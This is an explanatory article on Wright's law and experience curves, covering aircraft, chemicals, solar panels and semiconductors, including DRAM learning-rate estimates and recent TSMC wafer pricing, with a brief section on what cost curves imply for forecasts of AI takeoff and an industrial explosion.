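# Learning curves and Wright's law in the manufacture of chips, solar panels, batteries and robots

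## What is Wright's law, and what does a learning rate measure?

Wright's law is the hypothesis that each time the total number of units ever made of a product doubles, the cost of making one unit falls by a roughly constant percentage. That percentage is the product's learning rate, and the running total of units is its cumulative production, or experience. The law is named after Theodore Paul Wright, an aeronautical engineer who published the pattern for aircraft in 1936. Economists, consultants and energy analysts have since fitted it to solar panels, computer chips and dozens of other products, and many use it to forecast the costs of those products.

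### What Wright found

Wright was director of engineering at the Curtiss-Wright Corporation, an American aircraft maker. His paper, "Factors Affecting the Cost of Airplanes", grew out of studies he had begun in 1922. Mishina's *Learning by New Experiences*, a history and re-analysis of wartime bomber production, recounts that Wright plotted cost, or one component of it, against each airplane's sequence number. The curve fell steeply at first and then more and more gradually. On logarithmic axes, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, it looked like a straight line. Even after years of gathering data, he had fewer than 150 airplanes to go on in one case and fewer than 40 in another.

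Wright's original curve was an 80% curve, according to neoprimate's *Learning Curves*, a set of online notes. Each time quantity doubled, labour cost fell by 20%, to 80% of its previous level. The aircraft industry adopted the number as a rule of thumb, and RAND's *An Airframe Production Function* examines the reliability of the "Eighty Per Cent Curve".

Wright's own account was more complicated than the law named after him. According to Colasuonno (1967), in *An Analysis of Progress Curve Conceptual Advances and Progress Curve Uses*, a US Air Force officer's thesis on the early literature, Wright found that material and overhead costs also fell as quantity increased. But his curve for total cost changed slope at units 100, 1,000 and 10,000, and he assumed that the manufacturer made no major changes to the design during production.

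Wright's 20% also referred to a running average. The US Government Accountability Office's *Cumulative Average Formulation* gives an example in which the first 10 units cost an average of $100 each. On a 90% curve, the first 20 then average $90 and the first 40 average $81. J. R. Crawford, who worked with aircraft data from the Second World War, instead applied the constant percentage to the cost of the latest unit. The two versions differ most at the start. If the first unit costs $100,000 on an 80% curve, the second costs $80,000 in Crawford's version, but $60,000 in Wright's, because the average of the two must be $80,000. Over long runs, both versions give the same percentage fall per doubling. Most later work follows Crawford in tracking the current cost of a unit, as the formula below does.

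### The formula, and ten doublings

In symbols, Wright's law is

c = a·x^(−b)

where x is cumulative production, c is the cost of the x-th unit, a is the cost of the first unit and b is the experience exponent. Doubling x multiplies the cost by 2^(−b), however large x already is. The learning rate is therefore 1 − 2^(−b), and an exponent of 0.322 gives 20%. Taking logarithms of both sides turns the formula into log c = log a − b·log x, which is the equation of a straight line with slope −b. That is why analysts draw these curves on logarithmic axes.

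Many engineers quote the share of cost that remains after cumulative production doubles, so their "80% curve" has a 20% learning rate. Some of them call the 80% itself the learning rate. *Wright meets Markowitz* (Way, Lafond and colleagues, 2018) calls the remaining share the progress ratio and uses "learning rate" only for the reduction. It cites a 1984 survey by Dutton and Thomas in which the vast majority of learning rates lay between 5% and 40%. Most minerals and fossil fuels have exponents near zero, so their costs have not fallen much over the long run even as people have extracted more of them.

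Suppose that the first unit of some machine costs $100,000 and the learning rate is 20%.

| Doublings | Units made so far | Units added since the last row | Cost of the latest unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | – | $100,000 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $80,000 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | $64,000 |
| 3 | 8 | 4 | $51,200 |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | $40,960 |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | $32,768 |
| 6 | 64 | 32 | $26,214 |
| 7 | 128 | 64 | $20,972 |
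| 8 | 256 | 128 | $16,777 |
| 9 | 512 | 256 | $13,422 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 512 | $10,737 |

More than half of the total saving is reached by unit 8. The tenth doubling requires 512 more machines and lowers the cost by less than $2,700.

A learning rate measures the fall in cost per doubling of cumulative production, not per year. The yearly fall depends on how fast cumulative production grows. A factory that makes a steady 100 of these machines a year reaches unit 1,024 after about ten years. The next doubling takes about ten more years, and the one after that takes about twenty. The cost per machine falls by about 3% in the eleventh year and by about 1.6% in the twenty-first. If the factory instead expands so that its cumulative production doubles every year, the cost falls by 20% a year for as long as the expansion and the law both hold. For modest growth, the yearly percentage fall in cost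 is roughly the exponent times the yearly percentage growth in cumulative production, so 10% growth with an exponent of 0.322 gives a fall of about 3%.

Wright's law favours young products because their cumulative production can double quickly. One large order can double the total for a machine that exists in a thousand copies, whereas an industry that has made a billion units may need many years. Way and colleagues note that the law's effect is much harder to see in mature technologies because they have already accumulated so much experience.

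### What goes on the axes

The same product can have very different learning rates, depending on what is plotted on each axis. The B-17 bomber, which Boeing built at its Plant No. 2 in Seattle, is a well-documented case. Mishina reports that the first five aircraft of the production version, delivered in September 1941, took an average of 142,837 direct labour hours per airframe. By August 1944 the figure had fallen 89% to 15,316, and the fitted curve gives a learning rate of 27.9%. Over the whole run of 6,847 aircraft, however, the price the government paid fell only from $242,200 to $144,824, or about 4% per doubling. Materials made up a larger part of a bomber's cost than labour did, and Boeing kept improving the airplane during the run.

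Prices can also diverge from costs because profit margins change. A price war lowers prices without making anything cheaper to produce, and a shortage can raise prices while costs keep falling. Researchers often have to use prices anyway, because firms seldom publish their unit costs. The solar curve in Our World in Data's *Learning curves* uses prices. A watt of solar panel sold for $106.09 in 1976 and about $0.38 in 2019, while cumulative capacity rose from 0.3 to 578,553 megawatts. Those end points are 20.9 doublings apart and imply that the price fell by about 24% per doubling. A footnote on the page gives 19.3% for the same numbers, but this is an error. The price was 31% higher one doubling earlier, and the calculation wrongly uses 0.31 as the exponent b.

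The curve depends on whose units the horizontal axis counts. Wright counted airplanes from a single manufacturer. A plot for one plant, firm or product is a learning curve in the strict sense, while a plot for a whole industry is an experience curve, a term the Boston Consulting Group made famous in the 1960s. Thompson (*The Relationship between Unit Cost and Cumulative Quantity*, 2012) describes how the firm built its consulting business on the assertion that all costs, not just labour, fall by 20–30% with each doubling of cumulative output, without limit. He argues that there was never enough direct evidence that learning inside the firm causes such broad and unlimited declines. Counts can differ even within one product. Colasuonno points out that when an aircraft maker finishes its tenth four-engine airplane, the engine supplier has already made forty engines.

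Cost can also be plotted against annual production instead of cumulative production, but this implies a different cause for falling costs. Economies of scale depend on current output, because a bigger plant spreads its fixed costs over more units and can divide the work more finely. Learning depends on everything the factory has made so far. If output holds steady, learning continues to lower the cost but economies of scale do not. If output shrinks, economies of scale are lost, though accumulated knowledge should in principle remain. When Boeing cut back B-17 production in late 1944, labour per airframe rose from its low of 15,316 hours to 21,357 in December. Cumulative production was still rising, so Wright's formula alone cannot account for the increase.

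Wright may not have cared much about the distinction between learning and scale. Mishina suggests that Wright used the sequence number because airplanes took so long to build, and sold in such small numbers, that a monthly rate of output would have meant little. Wright's list of causes (more proficient workers, fewer interruptions, set-up time spread over more units, tooling that allows less skilled labour) closely resembles Adam Smith's account of the division of labour in a pin factory, which is an argument about scale. Thompson judges that only one of Wright's three explanations is unambiguously a form of learning. Statistics alone can rarely separate the two effects, because annual and cumulative production rise together in a growing industry.

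### Why Moore's law fits the same data

Time causes the same difficulty. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of the chip maker Intel, observed that the number of transistors on a microprocessor doubled about every two years. In its general form, Moore's law is the hypothesis that the cost of a product falls by a constant percentage a year, however much of it anyone makes. That looks like a rival to Wright's law. In 1979 Devendra Sahal, who studied technological change, showed that the two can be impossible to tell apart. Let m be the rate at which cost falls and g the rate at which cumulative production grows, both constant:

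1. Moore's law: c = B·e^(−mt)
2. Exponential growth: x = A·e^(gt), so t = (1/g)·ln(x/A)
3. Putting the second line into the first: c = B·(x/A)^(−m/g)

The third line is Wright's law with an exponent of b = m/g. If a product's cost falls by 20% every two years while its cumulative production doubles every two years, the data fit both laws exactly, and no amount of such data can show which law explains the fall in cost.

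Real industries come close to this case. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, assembled cost or price and production data for 62 technologies and found that cumulative production grew roughly exponentially in almost every one. Their direct measurements of b agreed closely with m/g. Because cumulative production is a running total, it also smooths out the good and bad years in annual output. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, show that estimates of the exponent are more precise when the growth of experience fluctuates a lot, which it typically did not in their data on 51 products. As these findings would suggest, the two laws have forecast about equally well.

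A straight line on logarithmic axes is thus weak evidence that production causes costs to fall. Clancy writes in the newsletter *What's New Under the Sun* that the plot would look much the same whether learning accounted for all of the progress or none of it. Some of the decline may be exogenous progress, such as better materials from another industry or advances in basic science, which would have come with time even if output had not grown. Lower costs can also cause production to rise, because a cheaper product sells more.

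The two laws give different forecasts when production departs from its trend. For example, a surge of orders might make cumulative production of the product whose cost has fallen by 20% every two years double every six months instead of every two years. After two years and four doublings, its cost would be 41% of today's under Wright's law, but 80% under Moore's law, which depends only on time.

### Takeoff and industrial explosion

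Forecasts about advanced AI involve surges of this kind. A takeoff is a period in which AI progress, and then economic growth, becomes much faster. An industrial explosion is a hypothesised feedback loop in which automated factories and robots build more and better factories and robots.

For a takeoff, the cost of chips matters most, because it determines how much computing power a given budget buys. In *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?*, Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill list better software, better chip technology and greater chip production among the feedback loops that could speed up AI progress. For an industrial explosion, the cost of robots and factory equipment matters most, because it determines how many new machines each round of investment buys. If the cumulative production of robots doubled every year, a 20% learning rate would let the same budget buy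 25% more robots each year, while a 5% learning rate would let it buy only about 5% more.

Whether cost falls with output, as in Wright's law, or simply with time matters more the faster output is assumed to grow. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill discuss the case for a physical economy that doubles every week. Ten weeks of such growth would double a product's output ten times, and under Wright's law with a 20% learning rate, its cost would fall by almost nine-tenths. If the cost instead fell by 20% every two years regardless of output, it would fall by about 2% in those ten weeks.

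## Why do costs fall as production accumulates?

Several factors lower a product's cost as production accumulates, but only some of them depend on how much is produced. A learning rate combines all their effects in one number.

| Cause | How it lowers the cost | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' practice | The same task takes less time and goes wrong less often | Repetition by the same people |
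| Process changes | Engineers remove delays, waste and sources of defects | Problems that turn up in production |
| Larger plants | Fixed costs spread over more units, and specialised machines pay off | Current output, not past output |
| Product redesign | The product needs fewer parts or less material | Design work |
| Research | A laboratory or pilot plant finds a better method | Research spending |
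| Cheaper inputs | Suppliers charge less for materials and components | The suppliers' own costs and markets |
| Knowledge from other industries | Makers adopt a machine, material or method from elsewhere | Progress elsewhere |

In chip factories, for example, process changes raise the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work.

The causes overlap. A thinner solar cell is a redesign, but the idea for it may come from a research laboratory or an engineer on the factory floor. *Nature of innovations affecting photovoltaic system costs* therefore starts from individual innovations and treats research, learning by doing and economies of scale as "higher-level mechanisms" behind them.

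The mix of causes can also differ between parts of one product. Atouife and Jenkins (2026) note in *The structure of technological learning* that solar modules became cheaper mainly through better design, automation and larger-scale manufacturing, while the costs around the module depended more on system design and installers' experience. A better factory lowers the price of modules everywhere, but improvements in installers' skills and local permit rules spread less easily from place to place. The non-hardware costs of a rooftop system are still much higher in the United States than in Germany or Australia.

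### Practice and new problems

Psychologists have found that people who roll cigars or read inverted text get faster with practice, along a curve close to a power law. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer (2020), in *Can stimulating demand drive costs down?*, observe that the direction of cause is clear in such experiments. The experimenter decides how often people repeat the task, so getting faster cannot cause them to repeat it more.

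Individual practice probably explains only a small part of the fall in a factory's costs. In work with Yaw Nyarko, Jovanovic (1995) put the gains from learning at a few percentage points for some tasks that people do alone, but at up to tenfold for group activities such as assembling airframes. He also warned that much of what looks like learning by doing is the result of costly early investment. Firms train workers, assign extra engineers and get new equipment running when production starts, and the benefits appear later as units accumulate. Even so, he thought the large number of real-world and experimental examples made a strong case that learning by doing matters a lot.

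The economist Kenneth Arrow gave the idea its standard economic form in *The Economic Implications of Learning by Doing* (1962). Growth models of the time treated technical progress as a function of time, as Moore's law does. Arrow called such trends "a confession of ignorance" and complained that they gave policymakers nothing to change. According to Geanakoplos, in *Arrow's "Learning by Doing" and Complexity Economics*, Arrow concluded from psychologists' theories that people learn by solving new problems rather than repeating old ones. He was also struck by Wright's finding, which he expressed as the labour hours needed to build the Nth airframe falling in proportion to N^(−1/3), a learning rate of 20.6%.

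The two ideas conflict, because the thousandth identical airframe should pose few new problems. Arrow resolved this by measuring experience by cumulative investment, meaning all the machines ever built, instead of by cumulative output. Each new machine changes the conditions of work and so gives people something new to learn from. One of his own examples, the Horndal ironworks in Sweden, fits this poorly because people there learned without new machines. The ironworks made no new investment for 15 years, yet its output per hour of work rose by close to 2% a year, or about a third in all.

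### What stays in the plant

Levitt, List and Syverson (2013), in *Toward an Understanding of Learning by Doing*, studied where the knowledge gained through production ends up. They used detailed records from a major car maker's assembly plant, covering hundreds of processes along the production line, to estimate how defect rates and labour productivity changed as the plant built more cars. Defects per car fell quickly in the first weeks of production and more slowly after that.

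The most telling evidence comes from the plant's second shift, which started several weeks after the first. Its defect rates started close to the level that the first shift had reached by then. If workers had held most of the knowledge, the newcomers should have repeated the first shift's early mistakes. Levitt and colleagues conclude that workers were an important channel for learning but did not retain most of the knowledge themselves. This fits the plant's systems for measuring and improving productivity. Once someone has reported a recurring fault and an engineer has changed the tool or the instructions, the next shift does not have to discover the fault again. A plant that grows by hiring new people therefore need not start its learning curve again.

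Better equipment can also be mistaken for learning. The standard case is the Liberty ship, a cargo vessel that American yards built in large numbers during the Second World War. In 1965 the economist Leonard Rapping attributed the large fall in labour hours per ship to production experience. In *How Much Did the Liberty Shipbuilders Learn?*, Thompson (2001) added data on the yards' capital investment from records in the US National Archives. The estimated rate of learning was sensitive to this addition, and Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer interpret the result as showing that extra capital accounted for most of the improvement in labour productivity. Thompson also found that part of the gain came from lowering the ships' quality.

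Management also seems to matter. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer describe a 1945 study in which rates of cost reduction varied more between shipyards than between types of vessel within the same yard. If the product alone determined the learning rate, the opposite should have been true.

### Research and expected sales

Chemical plants employ relatively little assembly labour, so they are a good place to look for causes other than practice. Lieberman studied 37 chemical products and found a strong learning effect that followed the industry's cumulative output and cumulative investment rather than calendar time. Economies of scale also had an effect, but it was small by comparison. The slope of the learning curve varied with research spending and with how capital-intensive production was, which suggests that experience was not the only cause of falling costs.

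Sinclair, Klepper and Cohen (2000), in *What's Experience Got to Do With It?*, fitted learning curves to 221 specialty chemicals from one Fortune 500 company. They then used the company's detailed cost and research records, and what its staff told them, to work out why some products had improved more than others. The link between cost and experience was strongest for products on which the company had run specific initiatives, particularly research into the production process. Production experience had generally neither prompted nor informed this research.

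Sinclair and colleagues argue that cost tracked cumulative output because of how the company chose its research projects. The company expected products that had sold well to keep selling well, and it favored research on products with large expected sales because the savings would be greatest there. A process change that saves $1 per kilogram is worth $5 million a year on a chemical that sells five million kilograms a year, but only $5,000 on one that sells five thousand.

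This result comes from one company in one industry, and it would be rash to assume it holds for aircraft or robots. But if incentives explain much of the fall in costs, orders that a firm expects to last could lower costs even before it has made many units, while a sudden boom that it expects to end would lower them less than Wright's law implies. Sales can also lower costs by paying for research, even if nobody learns much from production itself. Atouife and Jenkins cite evidence that solar firms financed their innovation out of revenue from the modules they sold.

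Some research has little to do with output. Lafond, Greenwald and Farmer cite work by Funk and Magee on technologies that made significant progress before anyone sold them commercially, when there was hardly any production to learn from. Research also doesn't always lower costs. In India, research-intensive sectors tended to have negative learning rates, apparently because firms used their research to make better products that cost more.

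### A model of trial and error

These causes have little in common, yet many products follow roughly the same straight line on logarithmic axes. In *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2011) offer an explanation based on a model that counts attempts to improve a design, whether they come from a worker, a laboratory or an investment in new equipment. The model simplifies earlier work by John Muth, who in 1986 treated a technology as a single part, and by Auerswald and colleagues, who later added parts that interact.

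Suppose production has one step, moving a box across a room, which initially costs 1. The firm repeatedly tries new methods at random, such as a forklift or a conveyor belt. Each new method's cost is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the firm adopts the method only if it is cheaper than the current one.

1. If the current cost is c, the chance that a new method beats it is also c. At a cost of 0.5 one attempt in two succeeds, and at 0.01 one in a hundred.
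2. A successful method costs something between 0 and c, or c/2 on average, so it saves c/2.
3. The expected change per attempt is the chance of success times the saving. With t for the number of attempts, dc/dt = −c × c/2 = −c²/2.
4. Dividing both sides by −c² gives d(1/c)/dt = 1/2. So 1/c rises in a straight line with the number of attempts, and c eventually falls in proportion to 1/t.

The shortcut gives the right shape but not the exact level. The exact average cost after t attempts is 1/(1 + t), or a tenth after nine attempts and a twentieth after nineteen. In the long run, each doubling of attempts halves the cost, which means an exponent of 1 and a learning rate of 50%. The power law arises because each success roughly halves both the cost and the chance that the next attempt will succeed.

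Good methods may be rarer than in the example above. In the model, the chance of beating a low cost c is proportional to c^γ, and a higher γ (gamma) means a harder search. The example has γ = 1.

Now let each part affect d parts, counting itself. When the firm changes one part, it has to accept new random costs for all d of them, and it keeps the change only if their combined cost falls. With two parts, the pairs of new costs that add up to less than the current total C fill a triangle of area C²/2. With three, they fill a pyramid of volume C³/6. Halving C therefore cuts the chance of another success to a quarter with two parts and to an eighth with three, because several draws have to be lucky at once. For a whole product McNerney and colleagues derive

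dc/dt ≈ −K·c^(γd+1), which gives c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)) in the long run,

where K is a constant. The experience exponent is thus b = 1/(γd), if attempts keep pace with production.

| γ × d | Exponent b | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 29% |
| 3 | 0.33 | 21% |
| 4 | 0.25 | 16% |
| 6 | 0.17 | 11% |
| 10 | 0.10 | 7% |

A value of 3 gives the usual cost reduction of roughly 20% with each doubling of production. The total number of parts does not affect the exponent, but having more parts prolongs the slow progress at the start. After that, a machine with thousands of parts can improve as fast as one with ten if each part affects equally few others.

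In most real designs, some parts affect many others and some affect hardly any. A part can get cheaper through a change that begins with it or with another part that affects it, and the route involving the fewest parts determines how fast its cost falls. The part that gets cheaper most slowly then determines how fast the product's cost falls, because its share of the total keeps growing. McNerney and colleagues simulated three seven-part designs 50,000 times each. When four parts tied for slowest, the total cost fell fairly steadily. When a single part lagged behind the rest, the total cost stayed flat for long stretches and then dropped suddenly.

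### Solar panels and tightly coupled machines

In the model, costs fall faster for modular products, in which engineers can change one part without changing the others. A solar panel seems modular, since its maker can try a different frame or glass coating without redesigning the cells. A walking robot seems to be the opposite, because a heavier motor in the wrist calls for stronger motors at the elbow and shoulder. If the search for better parts were equally hard in both products (γ = 1), and a typical change affected two parts of the panel but six parts of the robot, the learning rate would be 29% for the panel and 11% for the robot.

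Those counts of two and six are only illustrative. McNerney and colleagues plot historical costs for solar cells, coal plants, ethanol and transistors, but they do not calculate any technology's design complexity and compare it with the slope of its cost curve. Such a test would be difficult because the count depends on how finely an engineer divides the design, into whole systems or individual components. Nobody has a good way to measure γ separately either, so a slow curve could result from a complex design or a difficult search. Jessika Trancik, one of the four researchers behind the model, told MIT News that it was most useful for comparing technologies with similar components but different design complexity, such as rival types of solar cell. The model is much less suited to comparing solar panels with robots.

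Basnet and Magee found some evidence for the general idea in *Artifact interactions retard technological improvement*. They used the wording of patents to estimate how much the parts of different technologies interact, and found that technologies with more interaction improved more slowly. But they measured improvement in performance over time, so the result supports the ranking of technologies by rate of improvement, not the power law in cumulative production.

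The model also leaves out much of engineering. Its designers search at random, with no memory of what they have tried, and the links between parts never change, although good engineers do break such links. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) objects that models of this family ignore the exchange between science and technology. The firm in the model also rejects every change that raises cost, so its costs can never rise, whereas the costs of nuclear reactors have risen in much of the world.

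For forecasting, the most important assumption is that attempts to improve a product grow in proportion to the number of units made. The model yields Wright's law only if this is true. McNerney and colleagues treat cumulative production as one possible proxy for effort, alongside investment, research spending and time. If attempts instead grow by a constant percentage each year, regardless of production, the same model yields Moore's law.

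## How have chip costs fallen, and are they still falling?

Chip makers have lowered their costs in two ways. On an existing production line, engineers raise the yield, so that more of the chips on each wafer work. Every few years the industry has also moved to a new node, which fits more transistors onto the same area of silicon. Both enter the same calculation:

cost per working transistor = cost of a wafer ÷ (transistors on the wafer × yield)

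Over the long run, new nodes have lowered costs more than improvements in yield have. Making the lines on a chip 30% narrower roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit, because 0.7 × 0.7 is about one half. Even if each wafer then costs 20% more to process, the cost per transistor falls by about 40%. Yield can't keep producing gains that large because it can't exceed 100%, but raising it is the most plausible way for production experience to lower costs.

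### Yield within one node

A speck of dust or a badly printed line can ruin a chip. Suppose that defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, and that one defect is enough to ruin a chip of area A. Imagine dividing the chip into n tiny squares. Each square has a chance of about A·D/n of containing a defect, so the chance that all of them escape is (1 − A·D/n)^n. As the squares get smaller, this approaches

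Y = e^(−A·D)

where Y is the yield. With 0.1 defects per cm², a chip of 8 cm², about the size of the largest AI processors, has a yield of e^(−0.8), or 45%. If engineers halve the defects to 0.05 per cm², the yield rises to 67%. A standard wafer, 300 mm across, has room for about 88 such chips if one ignores the waste at its round edge. The number that work rises from about 40 to 59, and each costs a third less. For a chip of 1 cm², the same improvement raises the yield only from 90% to 95%, and the cost falls by 5%.

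| Defects per cm² | Yield of an 8 cm² chip | Fall in cost per working chip since the last row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 4% | – |
| 0.2 | 20% | 80% |
| 0.1 | 45% | 55% |
| 0.05 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.025 | 82% | 18% |
| 0.0125 | 90% | 10% |

Each halving of defects saves less than the one before, and a maker with a 90% yield can cut its costs by at most another tenth this way. Better yield therefore cannot keep cutting costs by a constant percentage per doubling of cumulative output for very long. The formula somewhat underestimates the yield of large chips, because real defects tend to cluster and designers can often switch off a faulty section and sell the rest.

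Memory chips have covered most of the range in the table. *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (Irwin and Klenow, 1994) reports that as much as 90% of output can be faulty early in a chip's production, and that the failure rate can fall below 10% with experience. It cites an estimate that yield accounted for roughly 80% of the cost of making one type of memory chip in 1982.

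As a factory makes more chips, defects fall only if someone finds out what causes them, which is hard in a process with so many stages. In *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996) counted more than a hundred main steps, involving hundreds of separate operations, in making an advanced chip of that time. Many steps relied on know-how rather than science, so engineers needed a lot of time to trace a yield failure to its source.

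Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, concluded that the learning curve came from deliberate work on yield and was not an incidental by-product of volume. This agrees with what Sinclair and colleagues found in specialty chemicals. Hatch and Mowery also found that introducing a new process slows learning on older ones, because engineers leave them to debug the new one. Wafers provide evidence of what is going wrong, but the number of engineers available to study it also limits how fast yield can rise.

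### Learning rates for memory chips

For years, the learning rate usually cited for chips was 28%. Irwin and Klenow traced the figure from a 1983 government report to a 1979 Commerce Department study, which used data from an investment bank's newsletter. The figure was based on the average price of all integrated circuits between 1964 and 1975, when the technology was still new.

Irwin and Klenow estimated learning rates from quarterly shipments by 32 firms between 1974 and 1992. The data covered seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory of a computer, from 4-kilobit to 16-megabit chips. They did not have the firms' costs, so they inferred them from the market price and each firm's market share, assuming that a firm with a larger share earns a larger markup. The estimated learning rates ranged from 10% to 27% and averaged 20%.

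They also found that a firm learned about three times as much from making one more chip itself as from a rival making one more, whether the rival was in the same country or abroad. Suppose a firm has made 10 million chips and its rivals have made 90 million. If each rival chip counts as 0.3 of the firm's own, the firm's effective experience is 10 + 27 = 37 million chips. If the firm alone makes another 10 million, its effective experience rises to 47 million and, at a 20% learning rate, its cost falls by only about 7%. Its cost would fall by the full 20% if the firm and its rivals all doubled their cumulative production.

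Experience with one generation of DRAM chips helped little with the next. Irwin and Klenow tested seven cases and found that it made a material difference in only two. Experience with 4-kilobit chips helped with 16-kilobit chips, and experience with 256-kilobit chips helped with 1-megabit chips. Seven new firms successfully entered the market for 64-kilobit chips without having made DRAM before, while five established firms left it. Each new generation therefore largely restarts the learning curve. The count of units also restarts near zero, so output doubles quickly at first and prices can fall a long way. Over its life, the 256-kilobit chip sold for as much as $196.13 and as little as $1.27.

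The 20% average is less reliable than its frequent use suggests. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend to one version of their model, the average was still 18%, but the estimate for the 1-megabit chip dropped from 18.4% to 1.3%. Time alone could explain nearly all of the decline for that chip, which is the problem Sahal identified in 1979.

Estimates of the learning rate depend just as much on assumptions about pricing. A firm that ships more 256-kilobit chips takes some sales away from its own 64-kilobit and 1-megabit chips, so it has a reason to limit output. When Siebert (2002) allowed for this, the estimated learning rate for the 64-kilobit chip fell from 51% to 28%. *Learning-by-Doing and Cannibalization Effects at Multi-Vintage Firms* (Siebert, 2010) made a similar correction for the 256-kilobit chip, but the estimate rose from 11.7% to 20.9%. One difference is that the earlier paper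 estimated how strongly the firms competed, while the later one assumed it. Both corrected figures are in the familiar range of 20–30%, but without real cost data, a change in the model can nearly halve or nearly double the estimate.

The later paper also found more carry-over between generations than Irwin and Klenow did. Each doubling of a firm's own output of the previous generation lowered its costs by 12.7%, though output from two generations back had no effect.

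### Learning rates for foundries

AI processors are logic chips, and most of their designers own no factories. They order wafers from foundries, which make chips to other firms' designs. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) uses 17,089 responses to an industry survey in which chip designers reported what they had paid for wafers between 2004 and 2019. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that designers without factories buy worldwide. Goldberg and colleagues left out memory chips. They treated each country as a single foundry because the data identify only the country of production.

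Their estimate depends heavily on what counts as experience.

| Output that counts as experience | Learning rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| The foundry's own, in the same technology | 4.5% | 3.6–5.4% |
| Also its own output in other technologies | 12.4% | 6.3–18.1% |
| Also other countries' output in the same technology | 22.3% | 16.4–27.9% |

Taiwan and Japan started making 90 nm wafers early, at high prices that fell quickly. China entered later at a much lower price, which then fell slowly. Its foundries seem to have learned very little if only China's own output is counted, but when Taiwanese and Japanese output is included, China's low starting price looks like the result of what others had already learned. Other late entrants followed the same pattern, which Goldberg and colleagues used to measure learning across borders.

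Government subsidies in the first years of production could also explain the pattern, and Goldberg and colleagues cannot rule them out. They also note that the cross-border effect may include better equipment, such as the lithography machines that the Dutch company ASML sells to foundries in many countries. In that case, part of the 22% is progress that foundries buy from their suppliers, and making more wafers might not bring it any sooner. The 4.5% figure is probably too low because it leaves out what a foundry learns from its other products and from its competitors.

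Irwin and Klenow's 20% is based on the price of a working memory chip, whereas Goldberg and colleagues' 22% is based on the price of a wafer, so the second figure does not directly confirm the first. Foundries and their customers share the risk of poor yields by contract. One agreement with TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the foundry business, required a yield of at least 65% on the first 300 wafers. When the yield rises above such a minimum, the customer gets more working chips for the same wafer price, and a curve based on wafer prices misses that gain.

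### Wafer prices at the leading nodes

Both sets of data end before the AI boom. Wafers have become much more expensive since then. According to HWCooling's *TSMC’s 1.6nm chips will be unprecedentedly expensive*, a processed wafer cost less than $5,000 ten years ago and now costs about $30,000 at TSMC's 2 nm node (N2). The reported price for the next node, A16, is up to $45,000.

TSMC does not publish its prices, so these numbers come from the press and supply-chain sources. They agree fairly well on 2 nm but not on 3 nm, where TrendForce, a market research firm, has relayed two conflicting accounts. The disagreement matters because TSMC advertises only about 15% more density at 2 nm than at 3 nm. If yields are equal, the cost per transistor changes by the ratio of wafer prices divided by 1.15.

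| Report | 3 nm wafer | 2 nm wafer | Rise in wafer price | Change in cost per transistor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HWCooling, citing China Times | $18,000–20,000 | $30,000 | 50–67% | +30% to +45% |
| TrendForce, citing EE Times | $20,000 | $30,000 | 50% | +30% |
| TrendForce, citing supply-chain sources | $25,000–27,000 | $30,000 | 10–20% | −4% to +4% |

A transistor on the newest node costs about the same as on the previous one if the lowest estimate of the price rise is right, and at least about a third more if any of the others is. In the past, doubling the density made it possible to cut the cost of a transistor by 40%.

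Prices for the same node have also risen. According to Dong's *追随三星，台积电所有制程，涨价10~15%？* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, TSMC raised some 3 nm prices by up to 15% for the second half of 2026, when demand exceeded its capacity. It also planned increases of up to 10% on mature nodes whose prices had not changed for three years. Its South Korean rival Samsung had already raised prices for its 4 nm and 5 nm wafers by 10–15% in July.

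*TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services* (Shilov, 2026) reported that TSMC planned to raise prices on advanced nodes by 5–10% in 2027. Customers who need more capacity than they originally ordered would pay another 10–15%. In November, TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reported that Taiwanese chip designers had started to receive notices of price increases for early 2027, and that some TSMC customers might have to pay in advance.

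This is the reverse of what Goldberg and colleagues observed up to 2019, when the price of a given type of wafer fell as the technology aged. Foundries can still be learning while prices rise. In mid-2025, Sims reported in *TSMC's 2nm wafer prices hit $30,000 as SRAM yields reportedly hit 90%* that yields for memory circuits on the 2 nm process were high even as its price climbed. TSMC took about 73% of the world's foundry revenue in early 2026, and Dong describes the increases as the start of a period of widening profit margins. Some of the rise is therefore profit and some reflects the more expensive equipment that newer nodes need, but nobody outside the company can separate the two precisely.

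### Cost per transistor and performance per dollar

Whether chips are still getting cheaper depends on what we assume the buyer wants. If buyers want transistors, there is strong evidence that the decline has stopped. Sims cites an analysis in which the cost per transistor has not fallen for more than a decade. Creative Strategies' *Foundry Economics in the AI Age* models the cost of manufacturing a large AI chip on successive TSMC nodes, and estimates that a billion transistors cost about $5.40 at N5, the 5 nm node, and about $11 at A16. The A16 figure is the middle of a range from the high single digits to the low teens, depending on wafer prices, yield and the density designers achieve, but even the low end is well above the N5 cost.

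Such comparisons somewhat overstate a new node's cost at first, because its yield can still improve while the older node's yield has already risen. But better yield could cancel a doubling of cost only if the new node's yield started below 50%, and the model already allows for variation in yield. The part of the increase that comes from TSMC's profit margin could shrink if capacity caught up with demand, but wafer prices would have to fall a lot to restore the old trend.

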